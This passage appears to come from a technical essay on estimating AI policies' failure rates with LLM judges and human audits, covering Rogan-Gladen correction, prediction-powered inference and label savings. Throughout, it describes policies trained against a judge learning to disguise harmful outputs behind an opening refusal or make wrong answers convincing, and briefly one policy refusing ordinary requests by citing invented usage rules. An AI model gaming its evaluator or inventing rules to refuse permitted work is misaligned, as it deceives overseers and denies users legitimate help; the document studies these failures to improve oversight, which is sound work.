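Unlike an old correction term, the Rogan-Gladen formula allows for a change in the failure rate. Suppose the evaluator moves to harder prompts and the failure rate doubles to 10%, while the judge still misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 2% of harmless ones. The judge's average rises to 10.8%. The formula corrects this to exactly 10%, whereas subtracting the old 1.4 points gives 9.4%. The old term fails because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless outputs as well as on the judge.

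Training against the judge changes the error rates themselves. The judge now misses 80% of harmful outputs, but the evaluator still has 10% on file. Applied to the new average of 2.9%, the old rates give

$$\frac{0.029 - 0.02}{0.88} \approx 1.0\%,$$

and the old correction term gives $2.9 - 1.4 = 1.5\%$. The table shows both cases. All figures are illustrative, and those for a fresh audit are averages over repeated audits.

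| Estimated failure rate | Harder prompts, same error rates (truth 10%) | After training against the judge (truth 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, uncorrected | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Old correction term | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen with old error rates | 10% | 1.0% |
| PPI with a fresh random audit | 10% | 5% |

After training, both old corrections are worse than no correction. They were built for a judge that overstated harm, so they lower an estimate that is already too low. The evaluator would not be able to detect this from the confidence interval. If the evaluator treats the old error rates as exact, the 95% interval around the Rogan-Gladen estimate runs from about 0.65% to 1.4%.

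If training had also eliminated the false alarms, the judge's average would be 1%, and the formula would give a failure rate of $-1.1\%$. The negative rate at least makes the error visible, unless the software replaces impossible values with zero and reports that the policy never fails.

The size of the error follows from a formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Writing $m_0$ and $a_0$ for the old error rates and $m$ and $a$ for the current ones, the bias is

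$$\frac{\theta(m_0 - m) + (1-\theta)(a - a_0)}{1 - m_0 - a_0}.$$

In the example, this is $0.05 \times (0.10 - 0.80)/0.88$, or about $-4$ points. The denominator is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to harm, so a change in error rates distorts the result more if the judge was worse initially.

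A cleverer way of reusing the old labels would not avoid this. Fiedler shows that if PPI uses labels from another model and the judge's error rates are assumed to carry over, the bias disappears only when $\lambda$ equals one divided by Youden's index. With that value, PPI becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the example, it starts from the old failure rate of 5% and adds $(2.9 - 6.4)/0.88$ percentage points, which again gives 1.0%.

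### When do error rates carry over?

The best argument for reusing old calibration labels comes from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They observe that people usually collect these labels in advance and reuse them as the models and questions under test change. In their simulation, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The model under test is right half the time, while the share of correct answers in the calibration data varies from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. With those settings, a PPI correction computed from the calibration data would estimate the model's accuracy at anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the share of correct answers in that data.

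The simulation holds the judge's error rates fixed, so it doesn't test whether they carry over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues justify assuming that they do by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge with the same instructions on both datasets. That reasoning fails when a policy is trained against the judge, because the harmful outputs are then of a different kind, even though the judge and its instructions stay the same.

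The same researchers also tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. Each trial split one dataset at random into calibration and test parts, so the error rates in the two parts matched by design. This was a fair test of the arithmetic and the interval, but it could not test the reuse of an old calibration.

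For judges whose errors depend on something besides correctness, such as the length or style of a response, they suggest measuring error rates separately for each type of response and then combining the corrected results. In the invented example, the natural groups would be responses that open with a refusal and those that don't. Training changes how many responses fall into each group, which the refinement can handle. But the judge accepts every disguised output, so the evaluator can't tell from its verdicts how many of the responses that open with a refusal are harmful, and would need human labels to find out.

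With fresh labels, there is little reason to use Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that tuned PPI does better still. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a random 10% of the votes as human labels, or about 40 to 50 per pair. Tuned PPI produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a win rate between 0 and 100%. With so few labels, the estimated error rates are noisy, and dividing by a small Youden's index magnifies the noise.

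These comparisons concern precision when the labels are a random sample. Chen and colleagues leave changes between calibration and test data to future work, so their results do not contradict those of Lee, Zeng and colleagues. An evaluator must choose between a precise method that needs new labels for every policy and an imprecise one that can reuse old labels if the error rates stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rates may change even when the evaluated model isn't trained against it. When people preferred an opponent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74% of the time for one opponent and 44% for another. Each figure rests on a few dozen labels at most, so the true gap could be much smaller.

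### Comparing policies with shared labels

Developers often want to know whether training has made a policy safer, rather than its exact failure rate. Mozer shows why pooling the labels from before and after training and applying one correction to both estimates fails to answer this. The shared correction cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other, so any difference between the judge's average errors on the two policies remains in the result, however many labels the evaluator collects.

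In the example, pooling equal numbers of labels from the two policies gives an average correction of $+0.35$ points. The estimated failure rate then falls from 6.75% to 3.25%, although the true rate is 5% for both policies. The uncorrected judge would have shown the same 3.5-point drop. Computing a separate correction term for each policy removes the bias.

Fiedler found a real comparison in which sharing labels between two models reversed their estimated ranking. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. Fiedler then imagined an evaluator who already had labels for Qwen and used them to calibrate the judges for both models. The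 table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method (true lead: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
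| Tuned PPI, labels from each model | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The judges were much more likely to reject Gemma's correct answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. A correction based on Qwen therefore treated Gemma's rejected answers as wrong and magnified the error. Tuned PPI, which used the same total number of labels as the shared calibration but divided them between the models, correctly put Gemma ahead. However, it overstated Gemma's lead by 9 to 10 points, and one of its two intervals narrowly misses the true value. This does not contradict the proof, since an unbiased method can still give an estimate far from the truth in a single draw. The estimates for both judges used the same random split of the questions, so their similar errors are not independent evidence against PPI.

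Neither model had trained against either judge. The two models made different kinds of errors and wrote in different ways, which was enough to change a judge's error rates.

Fiedler proposes checking whether Youden's index differs between the models before sharing labels. The check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points and the interval for the difference in Youden's index included zero. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, and the interval excluded zero. The check also requires human labels on the new model's outputs, which removes much of the reason for sharing. An evaluator who chose those outputs at random could use the same labels for PPI.

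### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Some methods require only that the judge's errors stay within stated limits. This is attractive because using labels to measure the judge makes the failure-rate estimate less precise. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of precision for a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. The test estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and uses them to convert the safety threshold into a threshold for the failure rate the judge reports. Every practical method tried in the paper, including versions of PPI, was less likely to certify a safe model than an ideal test given the exact error rates. Trustworthy outside knowledge about the judge would close part of that gap.

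Using error rates measured before training would be dangerous. Suppose the invented policy is allowed a failure rate of at most 2%. Under the old error rates, a policy exactly at that limit would have a judge's average of $0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.02 = 3.8\%$. The trained policy's average of 2.9% is well below this, so it passes the test even though it is harmful 5% of the time. Under the current error rates, the threshold would be 2.4%, and the policy would fail.

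Assumed limits on how often the judge's verdicts are right can also produce a range rather than a single estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) proves that if at least a share $\rho$ of flagged items are truly positive, the overall rate is at least $\rho$ times the share flagged. If at least a share $\kappa$ of accepted items are truly negative, the rate is at most 1 minus $\kappa$ times the share accepted. Before training, an evaluator in the example might cautiously assume that 60% of flagged outputs are harmful and 99% of accepted ones are harmless, when the real figures are 70% and 99.5%. These assumptions give a range of 3.8% to 7.3%, which includes the true failure rate. After training, they give a range of 1.7% to 3.9%, which excludes the true rate because only 34% of flagged outputs are now harmful and only 96% of accepted ones are harmless.

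Assuming a higher limit on the judge's miss rate is safer, but the resulting bound soon becomes uninformative. If the judge misses at most a share $M$ of harmful outputs, the failure rate cannot exceed $R/(1-M)$. For the trained policy, setting $M$ to 10% gives a ceiling of 3.2%, which is below the true failure rate. Setting $M$ to 80%, the judge's true miss rate, raises the ceiling to 14.5%. If the policy fooled the judge every time, $M$ would have to be 100% and the formula would give no ceiling.

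The limits are most likely to fail when the policy can already produce some kind of harm that the judge accepts, and training rewards that harm often enough for it to spread. In Wang's experiments, the best judge paired with the smaller policy went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%, exceeding even a 30% limit that would have looked generous beforehand. Switching to a judge that played no part in training may not make the old limits hold again, since the convincing wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled judges from other model families.

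Light optimization may leave an old calibration valid. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested a model that made mild revisions over six rounds, with no memory carried between rounds. The researchers found no moderate or large gain specific to the judge, and could rule out gains of 0.26 standard deviations or more. They caution that the result does not extend to optimizers that run longer or share context between rounds. Reinforcement learning runs longer, usually for hundreds of steps.

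It is better to derive the limits on the judge's error rates from current labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled outputs. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety labels for chatbot responses, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

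The researchers accept a small bias in return for lower variance. Their theory covers only error rates fixed at a single value, and it shows that a wrong value leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. It also shows that, at a failure rate of 5%, an error of one point in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate as much as an error of 19 points in the catch rate. Ordinary measurement error in the catch rate is therefore less worrying, but training in the invented example lowered that rate by 70 points.

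Confidence limits based on a fresh audit reflect the judge's current catch rate. A typical audit of 400 outputs from the trained policy would contain 20 harmful ones, of which the judge would catch four. The 75% interval for its catch rate would run from about 13% to 33%, which includes the true 20% and is far below the old 90%.

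## How many human labels does an optimized judge still save?

A fresh random audit keeps the estimate unbiased, but each policy needs a new one. The judge's verdicts reduce the number of human labels each audit needs. The size of this reduction depends on how strongly the verdicts correlate with the labels, and training against the judge weakens that correlation. In the invented example, training eliminates nearly all of the reduction, even though the judge still agrees with the reviewers on 94% of outputs.

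### The label savings factor

Without the judge, $n$ human labels give an estimate with variance $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$. Expanding the variance of tuned PPI shows what the judge adds:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{n} + \lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(f)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The middle term is the gain from verdicts that track the labels, and the last term is the noise that comes with them. At the best weight $\lambda^{*}$ the two combine, and the variance becomes

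$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^{*}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(Y)\operatorname{Var}(f)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdict and label. The *label savings factor* says how many times more labels a human-only audit would need for the same precision. It is the ratio of the two variances:

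$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The factor cannot exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many verdicts are available. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the same formula for a fixed pool of outputs that includes the audited ones, with $1-n/N$ in place of $N/(N+n)$. The two versions are nearly equal when the audit is a small part of the pool.

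For yes-or-no verdicts, $\rho^2$ is the product of two familiar quantities:

$$\rho^2 = (1-m-a)\times\bigl(\text{share of flagged outputs that are harmful} - \text{share of accepted outputs that are harmful}\bigr).$$

The first factor is Youden's index. The second is the best tuning weight, apart from the small adjustment for the size of $N$. Before training, their product in the example is $0.88 \times 0.70 \approx 0.61$, and the savings factor is at most 2.6. After training, Youden's index drops to 0.18 and the second factor to $0.34 - 0.04 = 0.30$, so the product is about 0.055 and the savings factor is at most 1.06.

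| Invented example, 400 human labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and reviewers | 97.6% | 94.1% |
| $\rho^2$ | 0.61 | 0.055 |
| Savings factor, at most | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 1.09 points | 1.09 points |
| Standard error, plain PPI | 0.81 points | 1.22 points |
| Standard error, tuned PPI with the best weight | 0.70 points | 1.06 points |

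Before training, the judge's verdicts made the estimate from 400 human labels as precise as one from about 980 labels alone. That figure is now 422, and a million more verdicts would raise it only to 423. Plain PPI is now worse than ignoring the judge, as the condition from Song and colleagues predicts, because the variance of the verdicts is 0.0282 and twice their covariance with the labels is only 0.0171. Keeping the old weight of 0.67 would give a standard error of 1.11 points, which is also slightly worse than using human labels alone.

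The saving shrinks long before the judge stops detecting harm altogether. If false alarms stay at 2% of harmless outputs, the savings factor is at most 1.75 when the judge catches 70% of harmful outputs and at most 1.35 when it catches half.

But the savings factor also falls when the policy gets safer and the judge's false-alarm rate stays constant, so a low factor does not prove that the policy has learned to disguise harm. In the version of the example where training replaced most of the blatant harm with harmless outputs, the judge still catches two thirds of the remaining harm, yet the savings factor is at most 1.27 because false alarms now outnumber correct flags by about two to one.

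### Why high agreement guarantees nothing

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can exceed the limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ when labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no. They use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that no such method has a smaller variance than tuned PPI with the best weight. The proof covers methods that use only the verdicts and labels and that draw the audit uniformly at random. To save more labels, an evaluator has to find a better judge, choose the audited outputs differently or use other information about each output.

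The paper's main result limits the saving when the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. If the judge's agreement rate with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the savings factor is at most 2.

In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of its outputs that are harmless, so the condition holds whenever the judge is wrong at least as often as the policy is harmful. Before training, the judge in the example was wrong on 2.4% of outputs and the policy's failure rate was 5%, so a saving of more than twofold was possible. After training, the judge is wrong on 5.9%, so the saving cannot exceed twofold. A safer policy requires a more accurate judge. Anthropic's figures imply a failure rate of about 0.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 with its consumer system prompt, so a judge would have to be wrong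 on fewer than 1 in 200 outputs before the saving could exceed twofold.

The limit on label savings is looser for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model, but the judge isn't guaranteed to reach it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most $2/\epsilon$. In the example before training, $\epsilon$ is 0.48, so the limit is about 4.2, well above the actual factor of 2.6.

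They also prove that at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, a judge can have exactly the right average and still save no labels. Such a judge is easy to build when failures are rare. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a judge that flagged 1% of outputs at random would agree with reviewers on 98% of them, more than the good judge in the example does. In the example, the trained-against judge agrees with reviewers less often than a judge that accepts everything, which would agree 95% of the time.

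Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, does reflect the collapse, falling from 0.78 to 0.22 in the example. Arawjo nevertheless recommends reporting $\rho^2$, because it translates directly into the number of human labels saved. In his simulations, a $\rho^2$ of 0.6 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 2.3, and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 multiplied it by about 1.5. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst case. He advises evaluators to aim for at least 0.4 and to drop a judge that falls below 0.2. In the example, the judge's $\rho^2$ starts above 0.4 and ends far below 0.2.

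Savings on real benchmarks have been modest even when the evaluated model wasn't trained against the judge. Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the day judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation, which they review, rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

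With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, asking for a probability instead of a yes or no improved the savings factor on every model tested, but the factor remained below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. For an exploited judge, the benefit would depend on whether it gives at least slightly less confident probabilities for the disguised outputs than for the honest refusals.

### Planning an audit with old figures

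Evaluators usually have to decide how many labels to buy before they have any. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out the number needed to detect a difference of a given size. Let $n_0$ be the number that would suffice without a judge. With $N$ verdicts available, the number falls to

$$n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,n_0 - N + \sqrt{(n_0-N)^2 + 4Nn_0(1-\rho^2)}\,\right].$$

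When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the number of human labels needed is close to $n_0(1-\rho^2)$. A judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.5 then halves that number, and one with a $\rho^2$ of 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

Suppose the example's policy may fail at most 2% of the time, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a violation when the true failure rate is 5%. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level then needs a standard error of about 1.07 percentage points, which takes 415 human labels without the judge. Adding the judge reduces that number to 164 before training, but only to 393 after training.

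An evaluator who plans with the first judge and audits with the second will buy too few labels. The formula uses a failure rate, a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which people often publish for their judges. If those figures predate the training, the evaluator will buy 164 labels. The estimate will still be unbiased, but the audit will have roughly a 44% chance, instead of 80%, of detecting the unsafe policy, whose failure rate is two and a half times the limit.

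### The cost of estimating the weight

The savings factor assumes the best weight $\lambda^{*}$, but the evaluator can only estimate it from the audit, so the guarantee from Angelopoulos and colleagues covers only large audits. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly what happens in small ones.

They analyse a version that splits the audit in two. Each half supplies the weight for the estimate made from the other half, and the final answer is the average of the two estimates. This keeps the result exactly unbiased. Write $c$ for the true covariance, $\hat c$ for its estimate from half the labels and $R$ for the judge's average. When $N$ is very large and both labels and verdicts are yes-or-no, their formula becomes

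$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat c-c)^2\bigr]}{n\operatorname{Var}(f)} + \frac{2c^2(1-2R)^2}{n^2\operatorname{Var}(f)^2}.$$

The first term is the variance with the best weight. The second is the variance added by estimating the covariance, and the third arises because the two halves depend on each other. Both extra terms shrink with the square of the audit's size, so they are negligible in large samples but still affect the variance in an audit of a few hundred outputs.

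In the invented example with 400 labels, the formula lowers the savings factor from 2.6 to about 2.1 for the model before training, and from 1.06 to 1.01 for the model after training. After training, the exploited judge saves about six labels, and with fewer than roughly 300 labels, this version of tuned PPI would be less precise than human labels alone.

That threshold is much higher than a common rule of thumb suggests. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that the split version helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$. The exploited judge's correlation is about 0.23, so by that rule 41 labels would suffice. But the covariance is much harder to estimate when failures are rare. It depends mainly on outputs that the judge flags and the reviewers also find harmful, which are 1% of the total after training. Half of a 400-output audit contains two such outputs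 on average, and one more or one fewer changes the estimated weight by more than half its value.

An evaluator could use all the labels for both purposes instead of splitting them. Mani and colleagues found that this tended to give more accurate estimates in experiments on protein-structure data. It introduces some bias, but in the example after training, the bias would lower the estimated failure rate by only about 0.07 points, compared with a standard error of 1.06. The confidence interval is a bigger problem because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as if it were known. The formula therefore always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. With 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

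Several remedies pull the estimated weight toward a safer value. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, point out that $\lambda$ is the slope of a regression of labels on verdicts, so the standard cure for a noisy slope applies. Ridge regression adds a positive constant to the denominator:

$$\hat\lambda_\alpha = \frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(Y,f)}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(f)+\alpha}.$$

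A larger $\alpha$ brings the estimate closer to the reviewers' average. The researchers began this work after finding that ordinary tuned PPI could do worse than human labels alone when labels were scarce. One of their tests estimated how often language models refuse requests, using more than 50,000 human-annotated answers. Arawjo shrinks the weight by an amount that depends on how much it varies when the labels are resampled. He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, but in the running example 30 outputs would include only one or two harmful ones.

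These methods limit the damage from a bad weight without making the verdicts more informative. The damage is small anyway when the judge is useless. If verdicts and labels were unrelated, the split version's variance would be $1+2/(n-2)$ times that of human labels alone, an increase of 0.5% with $n = 400$ labels. An evaluator who keeps an exploited judge in a tuned estimate therefore loses little, but has to plan for as many human labels as they would need without the judge.

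### Can a different judge restore the savings?

An evaluator can instead score the outputs with a judge that took no part in training. The human labels remain valid because a reviewer's verdict does not depend on which judge the evaluator uses. Whether the new judge saves labels depends on how it scores outputs that the policy learned to write for the old judge.

Zhou tested this with the 4-billion-parameter model whose wrong answers had become more convincing under its own judging. Other judges scored the same answers without any retraining. Zhou reports the rates at which each judge accepted right and wrong answers, but not the correlations. The $\rho^2$ values and savings factors in the table are calculated from those rates and the policy's accuracy, which was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after.

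| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | $\rho^2$ (calculated) | Savings factor, at most (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65% → 91% | 0.080 → 0.007 | 1.09 → 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.048 → 0.004 | 1.05 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.046 → 0.006 | 1.05 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 0.096 → 0.013 | 1.11 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.103 → 0.027 | 1.11 → 1.03 |
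| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.064 → 0.005 | 1.07 → 1.00 |

None of the replacement judges would help much. The best, the 14-billion-parameter judge, would make 400 labels as useful as about 411. The Llama judge's verdicts on the new answers carry almost no information about correctness. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 points, but it also rejected more of the right ones, 35% instead of 25%.

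Even before training, no judge in the table could have saved more than about a tenth of the labels, because all of them accepted a large share of the wrong answers. Training therefore could not reduce the savings by much. A safety judge that starts with a $\rho^2$ of 0.61 could lose more, but this experiment does not measure how much. The results do show that errors a model learns when trained against one judge can make other judges' verdicts less reliable, including those of larger judges and judges from other developers.

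The same thing has happened on open-ended tasks. The policy that Liu and colleagues found refusing ordinary requests by citing invented usage rules also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, yet it rated the policy's creative writing above that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter policy ranked above several frontier models.

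### Panels of judges

Combining several judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are for nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. If $k$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

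$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On the main dataset $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

No policy had trained against these judges, so judges can share errors even without optimization. But people disagree on many of the items, and judges might share fewer errors on clear cases of harm.

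Training can then push the policy toward outputs that the judges all get wrong. Zhou's strictest panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. After the policy had trained against its own judge, the panel still passed 55% of wrong answers in the run shown in the table, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent. The average over three runs was 65%. The panel did worse when it was itself used as the reward. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge that had no role in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

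Zhou also offers a proof that no sensible way of counting the votes can avoid the problem, but it rests on a strong assumption. All the judges must respond to the same quality, how plausible an answer looks, and be more likely to accept as it increases. Their errors must otherwise be independent. Under those conditions, every judge accepts an answer that looks plausible enough, and so does any voting rule that never switches from accepting to rejecting because one more judge votes to accept.

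The proof does not cover a judge that checks for something else. In the running example, a classifier that ignores how a response opens and searches the rest for dangerous instructions could catch the disguised outputs even if every judge on the original panel accepts them. What a judge checks for therefore matters more than which developer built it.

### Judges that answer first

An ordinary judge reads the proposed answer and decides whether it looks right. In Zhou's experiments, telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring made little difference, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The most successful alternative used the same 4-billion-parameter model but required it to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the proposed answer only if the two matched. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the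 proposed answer throughout.

The improvement occurs because a judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on such problems, which was about 7% for this model. The 71.9% rate under the weaker instruction was about ten times this limit, which shows that the proposed answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

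A stricter version hides the proposed answer until the judge has finished. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, before and after the policy's training. Those rates imply a $\rho^2$ of about 0.92 and a savings factor of about 12. In three further runs, Zhou used this judge as the training reward. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the policy did not become noticeably more accurate.

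A twelvefold saving does not contradict the twofold limit, because Zhou deliberately kept the policy weak, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems. Dorner and colleagues expect large savings when a strong judge evaluates a weak policy. When a new model is better than any available judge, the judge's own answers will often be the wrong ones.

Zhou found such a threshold on programming problems. A selection procedure picked the program the judge rated highest out of 16, and Zhou compared the judge's pass rate on the chosen programs with the results of hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge usually committed to a faulty solution, and its gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

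### Harm has no single answer to match

The policy can't persuade the arithmetic judge to accept a wrong answer, because only one number is right and the judge only has to compare two numbers. A harmful request, by contrast, has many acceptable responses, such as refusing, giving general safety information or helping with a legitimate part of the task. A judge that wrote its own response first and flagged everything that differed from it would catch the disguised outputs, but it would also flag many harmless ones. In the example, a judge that caught 90% of harmful outputs but flagged 20% of harmless ones would have a savings factor of at most 1.15.

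The judge could commit to a criterion instead of an answer. Before reading the output, it would list the information that would make a response to this request dangerous, such as particular quantities or steps, and then check whether the output contains any of it. Zhou names such committed rubrics, and tests a computer can run, as future work. Listing the information in advance might well help with the disguised outputs in the example, because an opening refusal doesn't affect whether the listed steps appear further down.

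However, the guarantee no longer holds with a rubric, because it depended on the judge accepting only an exact match with an answer that the policy could not influence. The policy cannot influence the rubric's list, but the judge still has to read the output and decide whether each item is present, and the policy can learn to write text that misleads it. The judge must also identify what is dangerous. If it leaves a crucial step off the list, it will accept every output that supplies that step, much as the small programming judge relied on its own faulty solutions.

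The available evidence on rubrics is discouraging but indirect. Liu and colleagues gave judges that score without reasoning rubrics written by a much larger model, which also served as the standard of quality. Policies trained against these judges still scored poorly by that standard. However, the experiment tested rubrics as part of a training reward on general instructions. It did not measure how many harmful outputs a judge catches when it fixes its criteria before reading them, so it does not settle whether the proposal would work.

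Executable tests are closer to the arithmetic case. If a user asks for code that breaks into a particular program, the evaluator can run the code against an isolated copy of the program and see whether it works, regardless of how the response describes it. This covers only harms with an outcome a computer can check, and it would miss code that fails because of a small error a skilled user could fix.

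An evaluator can test any of these judges without paying for a new audit by running it on the outputs that reviewers have already labelled and calculating $\rho^2$. Arawjo warns against then adjusting the judge's instructions to fit those labels, because the correction term would understate the judge's errors on the remaining outputs, and recommends using a separate set for tuning. The calculated $\rho^2$ will also be rough, because the audit contains only about 20 harmful outputs. If a new judge catches ten of them, compared with four for the old judge, and raises no more false alarms, the calculated savings factor rises from 1.06 to 1.35, but a 95% interval for the new judge's catch rate still runs from about 30% to 70%.

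## What if the judge's missed failures are rare?

An audit can correct the judge's errors only if it contains some of them. In the running example, an audit of 400 outputs from the trained policy finds about 16 missed failures, which is enough. But training sometimes makes missed failures rare. In the run by Lee and colleagues, they fell to about 0.5% of responses to harmful prompts. At such rates, PPI is still right on average over many audits, but the evaluator conducts only one, which may well contain no missed failures.

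### An audit that finds nothing

Consider a separate invented example. A judge flags 100 of 10,000 stored outputs, all of them harmful, and accepts the other 9,900, of which 50 are harmful. The judge's average is 1.0% and the true failure rate 1.5%. Missed failures make up 0.5% of outputs, and there are no false alarms. Reviewers label a random 200. The chance that those 200 include no missed failure is about

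$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

In such an audit, the judge's labels match the reviewers' on every audited output, so the correction term is zero and PPI returns the judge's estimate of 1.0%. Because the judge's error doesn't vary across the audited outputs, the estimated variance of the correction term is also zero, and the usual 95% interval for the failure rate of these 10,000 outputs has zero width. If the evaluator wants to generalize to similar prompts, sampling error in the judge's average widens the interval to 0.8–1.2%, which still excludes the true failure rate.

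| Missed failures in the audit | Share of audits | PPI estimate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.0% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.5% | 0.8% to 4.2% |

The remaining 2% of audits find four or more. The estimate averages 1.5% over all audits, as the proof of unbiasedness requires, but the interval contains the true failure rate only about 63% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low, because the audits that underestimate the failure rate most also report the least uncertainty. An evaluator who requires a failure rate below 1.25% would pass this policy in 37% of audits. With 100 labels instead of 200, 61% of audits would find no missed failures.

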